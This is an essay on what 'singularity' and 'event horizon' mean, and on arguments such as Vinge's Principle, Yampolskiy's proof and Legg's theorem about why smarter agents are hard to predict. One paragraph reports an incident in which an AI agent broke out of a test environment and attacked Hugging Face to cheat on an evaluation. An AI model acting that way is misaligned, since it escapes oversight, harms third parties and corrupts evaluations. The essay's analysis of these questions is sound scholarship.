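Both equations treat intelligence as one quantity on a fixed scale. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, deny that humans and machines are advancing along any single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. Even if people agreed on how to rank intelligence, the shape of the curve would depend on how they spaced the ranks. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The equations are easier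 to justify for things that can be counted, such as chips or people.

### A horizon without a curve

The event horizon thesis doesn't depend on accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. In the simplest model in Sandberg's overview, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, they draw level after 45 years without any acceleration. If nobody can foresee the actions of a smarter mind, that is as true the year after this slow crossing as it would be after an explosion. Conversely, chips could keep doubling for a long time even if nobody ever learned to build a mind, and the forecasts could stay accurate throughout.

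Years before his 2005 talks, Vinge agreed with Benford that his own idea of the singularity did not require anything to become infinite. He thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though he worried about its religious associations.

In September 1998 Vinge reduced his position to two points, neither of which involves a growth curve. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He repeated this comparative claim in 2005, and it is much weaker than the strong claim Yudkowsky later associated with him. Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly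 plausible to him.

### Other lists of meanings

Before Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already separated three ideas in the word "singularity" in Hanson's discussion: Verticality, meaning extremely fast technological development; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman minds; and Unpredictability, which he took to mean that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he regretted that some people had built Unpredictability into the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking about a future he considered partly foreseeable.

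Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". In a passage that Finney (1998) took up, Vinge reasoned that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than the brain can, and that the speedup might look vertical to humans. Hanson, writing as a participant, thought that speed was the radical part of Vinge's view. He argued that most people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected it within a few years. Hanson is right that the timing makes the forecast startling, and Vinge supported that timing mostly by analogy. But a slower timetable would not affect his claim about the limits of foresight.

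Another contributor, the writer Damien Broderick, reported a different set of three, which came from Sandberg. In the Transcension, people augment themselves or upload their minds and become something unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress is fastest, just before it starts to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events get too weird for people today to predict or understand. Broderick warned against confusing the Wall with the Transcension, because forecasters can't learn what will happen after that date from the fact that they can't predict it.

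Yudkowsky dismissed the Inflexion Point. A logistic curve starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, and its inflexion point is where it reaches half the height of that ceiling. He asked why anyone should care about that moment apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. He thought an idea needs premises and a conclusion to count as a school, so he was classifying arguments, while Bostrom was classifying what people might mean by a word.

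By 2009 Sandberg had found nine meanings in the literature. The table sets them beside the earlier lists, though the matches are only approximate.

| Sandberg's nine meanings | Nearest idea in 1998 | Yudkowsky's school |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology | Verticality (Bostrom) | Accelerating change |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | none | Accelerating change, core claim |
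| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves | none | Intelligence explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Superintelligence (Bostrom) | A step in two of the schools |
| Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict | Unpredictability (Bostrom), the Wall (Sandberg) | Event horizon |
| Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organization | Transcension (Sandberg) | none |
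| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | none | none |
| Inflexion point: growth begins to slow | Inflexion Point (Sandberg) | Rejected |
| Infinite progress in finite time | none | none |

Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. It is the only meaning of "singularity" that takes the mathematical term literally, and critics who assumed everyone held it have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. He says that either rapid change or superhuman intelligence could cause the prediction horizon. Vinge saw the same difference between von Neumann's view and his own.

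### Vinge in all three schools

Yudkowsky's three schools sort claims better than they sort authors. He puts Vinge in one school, but Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three ideas, and Sandberg cites it as an example of a text that uses several meanings of "singularity" at once. The paper opens with the acceleration of technological progress, "the central feature of this century", and the hardware trend behind Vinge's date also belongs to the accelerating change school. The paper describes the feedback loop too, as Vinge saw no reason why progress would not include "the creation of still more intelligent entities", on an even shorter time scale.

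In Vinge's paper, the hardware trend is evidence about when superhuman minds will arrive, and the feedback loop explains why the change afterwards would be fast. Vinge calls the creation of such minds the "precise cause" of the change. If hardware had stalled, he would have had to give up his predicted date, but he could have kept his account of what a singularity is, which requires superhuman minds. Yudkowsky classified him correctly on this point.

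The paper also avoids the mistake in the 2099 forecast, because Vinge uses the hardware curve to date events only up to the arrival of superhuman minds. He is less careful about the feedback loop. When he writes that progress will be "much more rapid" once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, he forecasts something beyond his own horizon. That forecast is consistent with the view that the later world will be less understandable, but not with the view that it will be absolutely unpredictable.

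### From a limit on sight to a point of no return

Some specialists moved away from the word "singularity". Bostrom wrote at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the book was not about exponential growth or the "miscellaneous notions" grouped under the name of the singularity. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much. Meanwhile, the heads of AI companies adopted it, along with the phrase "event horizon".

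Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He never explains "event horizon". Fortune (2025) took it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The context suggests a point of no return. Altman is clearly not describing a limit on what can be predicted, because he goes on to forecast systems that find novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He admits that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but near the end he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

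The physics of a horizon allows both uses of the metaphor. Vinge wrote as an outside observer who cannot see in, while Altman writes as a traveller who has crossed without noticing anything special. Altman's view fits his remark that things are so far "much less weird" than they should be, and his promise that living through the change will feel manageable. But a change can be irreversible without being unpredictable, so Altman's claim, even if it is true, does not support the horizon thesis.

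The rest of the essay draws on the other two schools. Altman says that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve", which is accelerating change. He also calls the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The essay is a fairly good example of what Yudkowsky complained about in 2007, when he said people were mashing the schools together into "Singularity paste".

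Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has used the image less consistently. In early 2025 he posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*), but didn't specify whether he meant the limit on sight or the point of no return. A year later, reacting to a website where AI agents post messages to one another, he spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*), which suggests a process with a beginning.

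In March 2026, however, Musk returned to something close to Vinge's meaning. When asked in Moonshots' *Elon Musk* (2026) whether democracy could keep up with AI, he said "it's called the singularity for a reason" and explained that it is hard to predict what happens. He compared it to a black hole and said it is hard to know what happens inside. Yet in the same conversation he called tenfold economic growth in about ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring a third world war. He also described AI progress as a series of S-curves, each seeming to head for infinity until returns diminish and another breakthrough comes along.

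By July 2026 both men were saying that the singularity was already here. Musk was responding to a run of AI news that included an incident at OpenAI, where an agent running on two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Press explanations of the word "singularity" disagreed. Ma had described Kurzweil's singularity as the merging of human and machine intelligence, while Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as a break after which technological progress is impossible to predict, which is much closer to Vinge's meaning.

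Riemer and Peter replied to Altman that the term has "a precise meaning". They credit Vinge with defining it as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself so fast that humans can no longer predict or control it. This definition combines all three schools and adds a loss of control. They argue that this has not happened, partly because a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards, and humans would have to start another training run to make a better one.

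Riemer and Peter are right about how models are trained, but this is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they suppose. Good's loop requires machines to design better machines, and a model can help build its successor without changing itself. Altman and Musk both accepted that people were still involved. Musk said in March that each model was already building the next, with humans "gradually getting less and less in the loop", and he expected full automation by the end of 2027 at the latest. If he is right, progress should speed up whenever AI takes over more of the research. But even a measured speedup would not show whether anyone could predict what the resulting minds would do.

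## Why should a smarter agent's exact moves be unpredictable?

The usual argument turns on copying. Arbital makes it with Deep Blue: anyone who knew exactly where the machine would play could make those moves and do at least as well. Spelled out, with "you" as an ordinary chess player, it runs:

1. If you could always predict Deep Blue's move, you could play that move yourself.
2. If you always played the move Deep Blue would play, you would play as well as Deep Blue.
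3. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot always predict Deep Blue's move.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion is only that a weaker player can't predict every one of Deep Blue's moves. That player might still predict nine in ten. The argument therefore doesn't imply the "absolutely unpredictable" future that Yudkowsky attributes to the event horizon school.

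The predictions also have to cover the positions you would meet in your own games. Someone who has memorized the 1997 match against Kasparov can predict every move in a replay, but will soon be unable to predict the moves in a new game.

### Vinge's Principle and rich domains

Arbital generalizes the argument into Vinge's Principle, according to which less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Programmers who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to foresee its moves without a machine's help, which matters to anyone who must approve such a program in advance.

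The condition about perfect play excludes games like tic-tac-toe. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich", relative to a given level of intelligence, if agents at that level can't make perfect decisions in it. Most adults who have played a few games of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so if they go first, they can force at least a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

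The opponent's moves can still be unpredictable. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play from any of the nine opening squares, so a perfect player may start anywhere. The third premise fails in tic-tac-toe because nobody plays better than you do. If one agent really outperforms another at some task, the weaker one's play cannot be perfect, so the domain is rich relative to the weaker one. The condition therefore adds no new assumption to the argument and only identifies where a superior player can exist.

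Size alone does not make a domain rich. In the game of Nim, players take counters from heaps, and a simple arithmetic rule finds the winning move whenever there is one, even with a million counters in each heap. Researchers proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with best play, but no human can play it perfectly unaided, so it is still rich for humans.

The sources disagree about whether chess is a rich domain. AISafety.info counts a domain as rich if either its strategies are too many or too irregular to search, as in chess, or its known rules set no firm limit on what an agent can achieve, as in geopolitics. The reference entry *rich domain* requires both conditions. By that stricter test, chess as an abstract game is not rich, because its rules fix everything that can happen, and the entry *logical game* reaches the same conclusion. The rules don't limit what can happen when two people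 play chess in a room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a player could bribe the opponent with candy, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or shoot the opponent.

The copying argument needs only the first feature, a space too large to search. The second feature matters for cognitive uncontainability, which means that people cannot fully imagine or search an agent's options. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's Principle. This is only half right, since a chess player cannot search Deep Blue's options effectively but can list every legal move. That an agent might do something nobody has thought of is a separate claim about unknown rules, which the copying argument does not establish.

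### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction that such prediction is impossible for a superintelligence. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

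Yampolskiy rightly concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The proof by contradiction starts by assuming that somebody can predict precisely and consistently, so it rules out only a perfect predictor. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, acknowledges that the proof leaves room for occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and asks how much predictability, short of perfection, would be sufficient.

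Anyone who can predict a chess player's move can also make it, because anyone can push a piece. In other activities, the predictor may lack the skill to copy the decision. A tennis fan may know that the champion will serve hard down the middle, try the same serve, and hit the net. The predictor also has to want to copy. A commenter on the forum post *more on predicting agents* imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict the other but believes their own way is better, so one of them may be a perfect predictor and still do worse by ignoring good advice. The proof holds in this case only if "smarter" means doing better than the other person could do, rather than better than they actually do.

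The next step in the argument is that a person who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart as it is. Whether this follows depends on what "smart" means. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as not rigorous and add the note "definition of superhuman?". If being smart means only making good decisions, the step holds. If it also means reaching them quickly, or through one's own understanding, a person could make all the same decisions as the superintelligence and still be less smart.

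Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. This rule has much less support than the proof. The weak player in *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same guess for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, so a wider gap need not make the guesses worse. Surprise also has a limit. If a player picks among 20 legal moves by rolling a 20-sided die, even the best forecaster faces 4.3 bits of surprise on average. A player choosing among those moves, however intelligent, can't cause more surprise than that to someone who gives each move equal probability.

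### Working the program by hand

Someone with enough time to work through Deep Blue's program on paper for each move could predict its moves, but could also play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves the calculation produces. The third premise is then false along with the conclusion, so the case is not a counterexample to Vinge's Principle. It seems like one only if the person has centuries to predict a move but three minutes to play one.

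Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its search, and more than 500 years to reproduce three minutes.

Computing power matters in the same way. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) discusses whether one person, Alice, could predict another, Bob. He explains that limits on computation don't prevent this, because Alice needs only "a bit more computational power" than Bob has. If n is the length of the input, a program that runs for about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem rules out doing this for all such programs in significantly fewer than n² steps. Alice can foresee everything Bob does if she has his program, his inputs and a slightly faster machine, even if he is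 brilliant and she is a slow thinker. For human beings, Aaronson thinks the interesting question is whether anyone could physically gather that information.

The argument holds only if the predictor and the player have the same limits on time, computing power and information. It does not apply to an inspector who has a week to check a move that the machine made in a second. It also does not rule out a prediction that arrives after the move, because that is too late to help anyone copy it.

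Those limits must also cover access to the machine's output. Otherwise, you could play two games against Deep Blue at once, with White in one and Black in the other, and copy its moves between them. Whatever it plays as White on the first board, you play as White on the second, and whatever it replies there, you play on the first. Deep Blue is then playing itself, so you are certain to score one point out of two against a superhuman player, even if you don't know how the pieces move.

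Reading a machine's strategy can even be more useful than matching it. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) considers a person who may read and copy an AI's strategy, while the AI cannot predict the person. He argues that if this person is also rational, no superhuman general AI can exist. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the pot grows. By strict backward reasoning, each player should stop at once, but in experiments with long versions of the game most people continue and earn much more. An AI that nearly always stops at the first move therefore does worse than the average human. If the AI continues, a person who has read its strategy can stop just before the AI would and take the larger share.

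Ismail requires that a superhuman AI never lose to this person in any game, which is a severe test when the person can read its strategy. By assuming the person is rational, he also assumes they have whatever computing power they need to work out the best reply. He grants that a superhuman AI may exist if the person has no access to its strategy. The result therefore concerns the value of that access, and is little evidence of how well people could predict a machine whose strategy they cannot read.

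### How far partial prediction goes

A player who predicts most of an expert's moves may still play far worse than the expert, because errors compound. Researchers study this under the name of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by watching an expert perform it. Suppose the task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and the copier guesses the expert's action wrongly with probability ε at each step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, cite an earlier result that limits the copier's shortfall, up to a constant factor:

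$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{copier}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

J is the expected total score. The square appears because a mistake can also lower the score on later steps. After one mistake, the copier may be in a situation the expert would never have entered, and may score nothing from then on. The table shows this for a 40-step task, assuming that the copier never recovers and that errors are independent.

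| Wrong guesses | Chance of 40 correct guesses in a row | Average points lost, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 67% | 7.2 |
| 5% | 13% | 23.4 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 31.1 |

A copier who is right 19 times in 20 can thus lose more than half the points. This is the worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports an example in which the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method of learning from an expert avoids this growth in every task, even if the learner can ask the expert questions along the way. A learner who knows exactly how each action changes the situation, as a chess player does, can do somewhat better.

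An observer can therefore predict a machine's moves fairly well and still be much less skilled than the machine. Finding most of its moves unsurprising gives the observer no reason to conclude that they could replace it.

### Unpredictable without being better

The copying argument shows that a weaker player must fail to predict some of a stronger player's moves, but not that every player who fails to predict is weaker. Two grandmasters of equal strength may open differently, one with the king's pawn and the other with the queen's, because both moves are good. Each will often guess the other's choice wrongly.

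*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) contains a similar one-way formal result about idealized machines that know mathematical statements. It measures a machine's intelligence by how large an ordinal the machine can reach, where ordinals are numbers that continue the count past infinity. Informally, if machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B, because A can collect all the ordinals B knows of and name a larger one. The converse is false, because A can be more intelligent than B without knowing B's code or whether B is truthful.

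An agent of any intelligence can also be unpredictable because the observer doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses what an observer can infer about an AI's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. If the AI learns that some features of its environment have changed, but nothing specifies how, it could interpret the change in almost any way. The paper proves that the observer then cannot predict the AI's choice in any context, and the proof does not assume that the AI is smarter than the observer.

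Randomness has the same effect. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability, and no intellect can predict the next throw of someone who does this. A rival can still copy the strategy by using the same probabilities. So for an agent that randomizes, the copying argument has to be about predicting its probabilities, not its individual moves.

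An agent less capable than humans can still be hard to predict if it looks for solutions where they do not. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on an AI that is less competent than humans overall but surprises them because it searches a part of a rich domain that they handle badly.

Being stronger in one domain also does not make an agent unpredictable in another. Deep Blue's superiority at chess was no reason to expect surprising play from it at bridge, which it could not play. An agent that outperforms people at nearly everything may still fail to outperform them at a few tasks, and the argument does not apply to those. Even within chess, it does not apply to every position, since a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when only one is legal.

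### Legg's theorem

The nearest strict theorem comes from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads any finite beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before then. It has unlimited time, memory and data.

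Legg measured complexity, written K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job. For a sequence ω the job is to generate it, and for a predictor p it is to make the same guesses. He proved that for every n,

$$p \text{ learns every } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega) \le n \ \Rightarrow\ K(p) > n - c$$

where c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p. In words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

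For any predictor, the proof constructs an infinite contrarian sequence, in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols before it. If the predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111… If it guesses 0 at first and then repeats the previous symbol, the sequence is 101010… The predictor gets every symbol wrong, though the sequence may be very simple.

A program can generate the contrarian sequence by running the predictor p and flipping each guess. The flipping adds a fixed c bits of code, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less, the contrarian sequence must have complexity greater than n, because the predictor never learns it. So K(p) + c is greater than n, which is the theorem.

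The bound is close to the best possible, because Legg also showed that a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, can learn every sequence up to complexity n. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Letting the predictor give probabilities doesn't help, since the contrarian can always choose the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

This result does not prove Vinge's Principle, because a complex program is not necessarily an intelligent one. Adding a million random digits to a program makes it more complex but no more intelligent. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end would be far stronger than any human if a computer could ever finish running it. Yet it needs only a few pages of code, so its complexity is low, and a predictor hardly longer than the program itself could predict all its moves.

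The theorem also concerns all sequences up to a given complexity, and a simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's example is a long random string followed by endless zeros. A predictor that always guesses 0 gets many of the early symbols wrong but makes no mistakes once the random string ends.

Another of Legg's results further limits the theorem's relevance to real machines. He described a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce once n is large enough. Any machine that acts at a steady pace, imagined as running forever on its own, easily meets this condition. But after seeing 100 symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. The obstacle to predicting the output of machines that people could actually build is therefore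 computing time, not the length of the predictor. Time was also the obstacle for the person working through Deep Blue's program on paper.

Legg notes that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that include computing time, provided flipping one symbol takes little computation. That brings the theorem closer to Vinge's Principle, but the hard cases are still contrarians. A contrarian needs no insight of its own because it has a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what that copy predicts.

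### Why Rice's theorem does not help

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem as closely related to his result. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as ever producing a particular output. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that the theorem generalizes Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt.

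Rice's theorem gives no reason why smarter programs should be harder to predict than others. It concerns methods that must work for every program, including very simple ones. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop on finding one. Whether that program ever stops is a hard question in number theory, even though the program is not intelligent. The theorem also applies to all predictors, so a superintelligence could no more build a universal decision method than a human could.

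For a particular program, the question may be easy to answer. A chess machine that must move within three minutes performs a finite calculation, so anyone with a second copy can find its next move by running it. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction and the unpredictability of superhuman AI as a limit on induction, which suggests that the theorem does not establish the unpredictability.

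### The version that survives

The copying argument proves a limited claim when the task and resources are fixed. Suppose agents A and B face the same task with the same information and available actions, and A has a fixed amount of time and computing power for each decision. If B scores higher on average than A could by any method within those limits, then A cannot, within the same limits, correctly predict B's choice in every situation B would face in A's place. If B randomizes and A can too, A cannot always predict B's probabilities correctly.

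When B does not randomize and the result is a score between 0 and 1, as in a game of chess, the argument also gives a number. As long as A's guesses are correct, a copied game is identical to the game B would have played. The result can differ only in games with at least one wrong guess, and the share of such games cannot exceed the average number of wrong guesses per game. Therefore

$$\text{wrong guesses per game} \ \ge\ S_B - S_A$$

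where S_B is B's average score and S_A is the best average A can achieve.

Suppose an engine would score 0.95 against a certain grandmaster, and a club player at best 0.01. If the club player chose his moves by guessing the engine's, he would have to guess wrong at least 0.94 times per game on average, which is about 2.4 percent of the moves in a 40-move game. This bound is consistent with his guessing almost 98 percent of the engine's moves correctly and still losing nearly every game, so how unpredictable the engine is to him can only be found by measurement.

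## How can the outcome be foreseen when the moves cannot?

Suppose a chess player guesses each of her opponent's moves correctly 60 percent of the time. If the guesses are independent, her chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, or about 1.3 in a billion. Yet if her opponent is rated 1,200 Elo points above her, she can be almost certain that she will lose.

Yudkowsky took up this puzzle in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. He makes the same guesses about Kasparov's moves as about a lesser grandmaster's, so he asked what he means by believing that Kasparov is the better player, and whether that belief is only ignorance. He answered that he expects the final position to be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov. This prediction is vague, but a draw or a loss would count against it.

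The drive to the airport works the same way. If the route has 20 junctions with three ways to go at each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of turns. The visitor has no idea which one his friend will take, yet he expects to reach the airport in time for his flight. Forecasters usually start from the present and run a model forward step by step, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes a shortcut lets them skip the steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. But that shortcut also gives the coin's face at minute 37, while the visitor can forecast only his arrival. For that, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the drive begins.

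### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for an observer's state of mind when predicting an agent smarter than the observer. The observer becomes less confident of the agent's exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. Arbital rejects the view that people are "epistemically helpless and can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to compare positions.

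Confidence about the moves and confidence about the result don't always change together. Once an opponent is far stronger than the observer, as Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster both were for Yudkowsky, extra strength may change only the forecast of the result.

### A player built from your own guesses

Arbital's RandomBlue thought experiment separates beliefs about moves from beliefs about results. At every turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and a computer picks RandomBlue's move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same whether you are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

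Suppose you assign 95 percent probability in each position to moves that look sensible and 5 percent to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has calculated something you haven't. If the apparent blunders are usually as bad as they look, RandomBlue has roughly a 5 percent chance of blundering each turn. Its chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average it will make two.

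Yudkowsky, who had earlier built the same kind of player from his guesses about Kasparov, noted that it would play much worse than Yudkowsky himself. He always plays the best move he can find, whereas the randomized player makes that move only as often as he expects Kasparov to. One of his readers suspected that the player had another weakness, because it might follow a move that served one good plan with a move that served another.

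The difference between the two opponents is clearest when they surprise you. Suppose a move seems to throw away the queen, but you think there is a 5 percent chance that it is the best move on the board. If you trust Deep Blue to find the best move, you expect it to play this one in just those 5 percent of cases. RandomBlue will also play it 5 percent of the time, but whether or not it is any good. So if Deep Blue gives up its queen, you conclude that the sacrifice works, whereas if RandomBlue does it, you learn nothing about the move and should still think it 95 percent likely to be a mistake.

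This reasoning holds even if Deep Blue sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it would play the sacrifice 80 percent of the time when the sacrifice is the best move and 1 percent of the time when it isn't. After seeing the sacrifice played, you should still be about 81 percent confident that it is sound.

According to Arbital, a very unexpected move by Deep Blue mostly means it has found something better than the move you had in mind. But a move can also be unexpected merely because another one looked so good. If you put 95 percent on an obvious recapture and Deep Blue retreats instead, the recapture may lose to a trick you had missed, and Deep Blue is then worse off than you thought. The player's alternatives matter too. A queen sacrifice is alarming from a player with several other good moves, but it may be desperation from one who was already losing.

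### Why the observer's computing power must be limited

Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, so in principle your forecasts of single moves already contain a forecast of the whole game. Let W be the set of all games that Deep Blue wins, each written as a list of moves m₁, m₂ and so on by both players. The laws of probability then require

$$P(\text{Deep Blue wins}) = \sum_{g \in W} \ \prod_{t} P(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

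The product multiplies the probabilities of all the moves in a game g, each given the moves before it, and the sum adds these products over the games. RandomBlue draws its moves from the same probabilities, so if its opponent replies in the same way, its chance of winning is the same sum. Anyone who could do this calculation would therefore have to give both players the same chance of winning.

Nobody can work out the result by going through every possible game, because there are too many. Even if one player had only two plausible moves at each of 40 turns, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to play that side alone. People forecast the moves from the position and the result mostly from the player's record, and they can't check one forecast against the other. Arbital attributes the mismatch between the two forecasts to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that people don't know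 everything that follows from what they know.

An observer without this limit could also calculate whether each strange move was sound, so she would learn nothing more about its soundness from seeing Deep Blue choose it. She would give almost no probability to blunders, so a RandomBlue that drew its moves from her forecasts would play about as well as Deep Blue. A reader of Yudkowsky's made the similar point that a player choosing moves at random from Kasparov's forecasts of his own play would be very strong.

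Your two forecasts are thus strictly inconsistent, but trusting the player's record is still reasonable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the output of long computations. It learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the statements directly. Whether Deep Blue would beat a certain other program is also a question about the output of a long computation, and a record of past wins is good evidence about the answer before that computation is run.

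The airport example is slightly different from chess, because the visitor has no map. Even with unlimited computing power he could not work out the right turns, since they depend on streets he has never seen. A driver who chose at each junction according to the visitor's probabilities would wander about the city. So an observer can be sure of the result but unsure of the steps because he lacks either computing power or facts. In chess he can lack only computing power, since all the facts are in view.

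### Surprises from bad players

Another reader objected that a player who moves completely at random is surprising too. You can't predict its moves, but you are confident it will lose, and every absurd move makes you more confident. This is true, so surprise combined with confidence about the result can't identify a strong player. You need other evidence to tell whether to expect a player to win or lose.

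A move alone doesn't help you tell Deep Blue from RandomBlue, because by design both make any given move as often as you expect. If you start out thinking the two are equally likely to be your opponent, the odds stay even after a strange move until you see how it turns out. If only 5 percent of such moves are sound and Deep Blue plays only the sound ones, a strange move that turns out to be sound is 20 times as likely to have come from Deep Blue. You should then be about 95 percent sure that you are playing Deep Blue.

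Yudkowsky had written that his random player would sometimes blunder by opening with a two-square push of the pawn in front of the king's knight, which the real Kasparov would never do. Other readers objected that if he was sure of that, he should have given the move zero probability, and then the random player would never make it either. They were right that "never" has to mean "very rarely" here, but their objection applies only to moves that the observer can recognize as absurd.

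Suppose each position offers five strange-looking moves and you give each a 1 percent chance of being played. Over 100 positions, Deep Blue plays five of these 500 moves, as you forecast, so you are well calibrated. Those five are excellent and the other 495 are blunders. You could not have given the blunders a zero chance because you couldn't tell them from the good moves. RandomBlue will also play about five of the 500, but it picks them at random, so there is about a 95 percent chance that all five are blunders.

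### Pinball, gas and cellular automata

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected to the airport example. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path among the bumpers, the commenter argued, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. "Is gravity really such a genius?" The best reply in the discussion was that someone who knows the probability of each bounce can prove from those probabilities alone that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

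The RandomBlue trick turns this reply into a test. The observer's forecasts of each step are used to generate random steps in place of the real ones, to see whether the outcome stays the same. A simulated ball that bounces at random with the right probabilities still drops into the hole, but a simulated Kasparov whose moves are drawn at random from the observer's forecasts no longer wins.

Many forecasts in physics are like the one about the pinball. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office room, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure remains steady because it depends on averages over huge numbers of molecules.

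The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after, say, a million steps than to go through all million. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that such a process can still be predicted if the forecaster accepts a less detailed answer.

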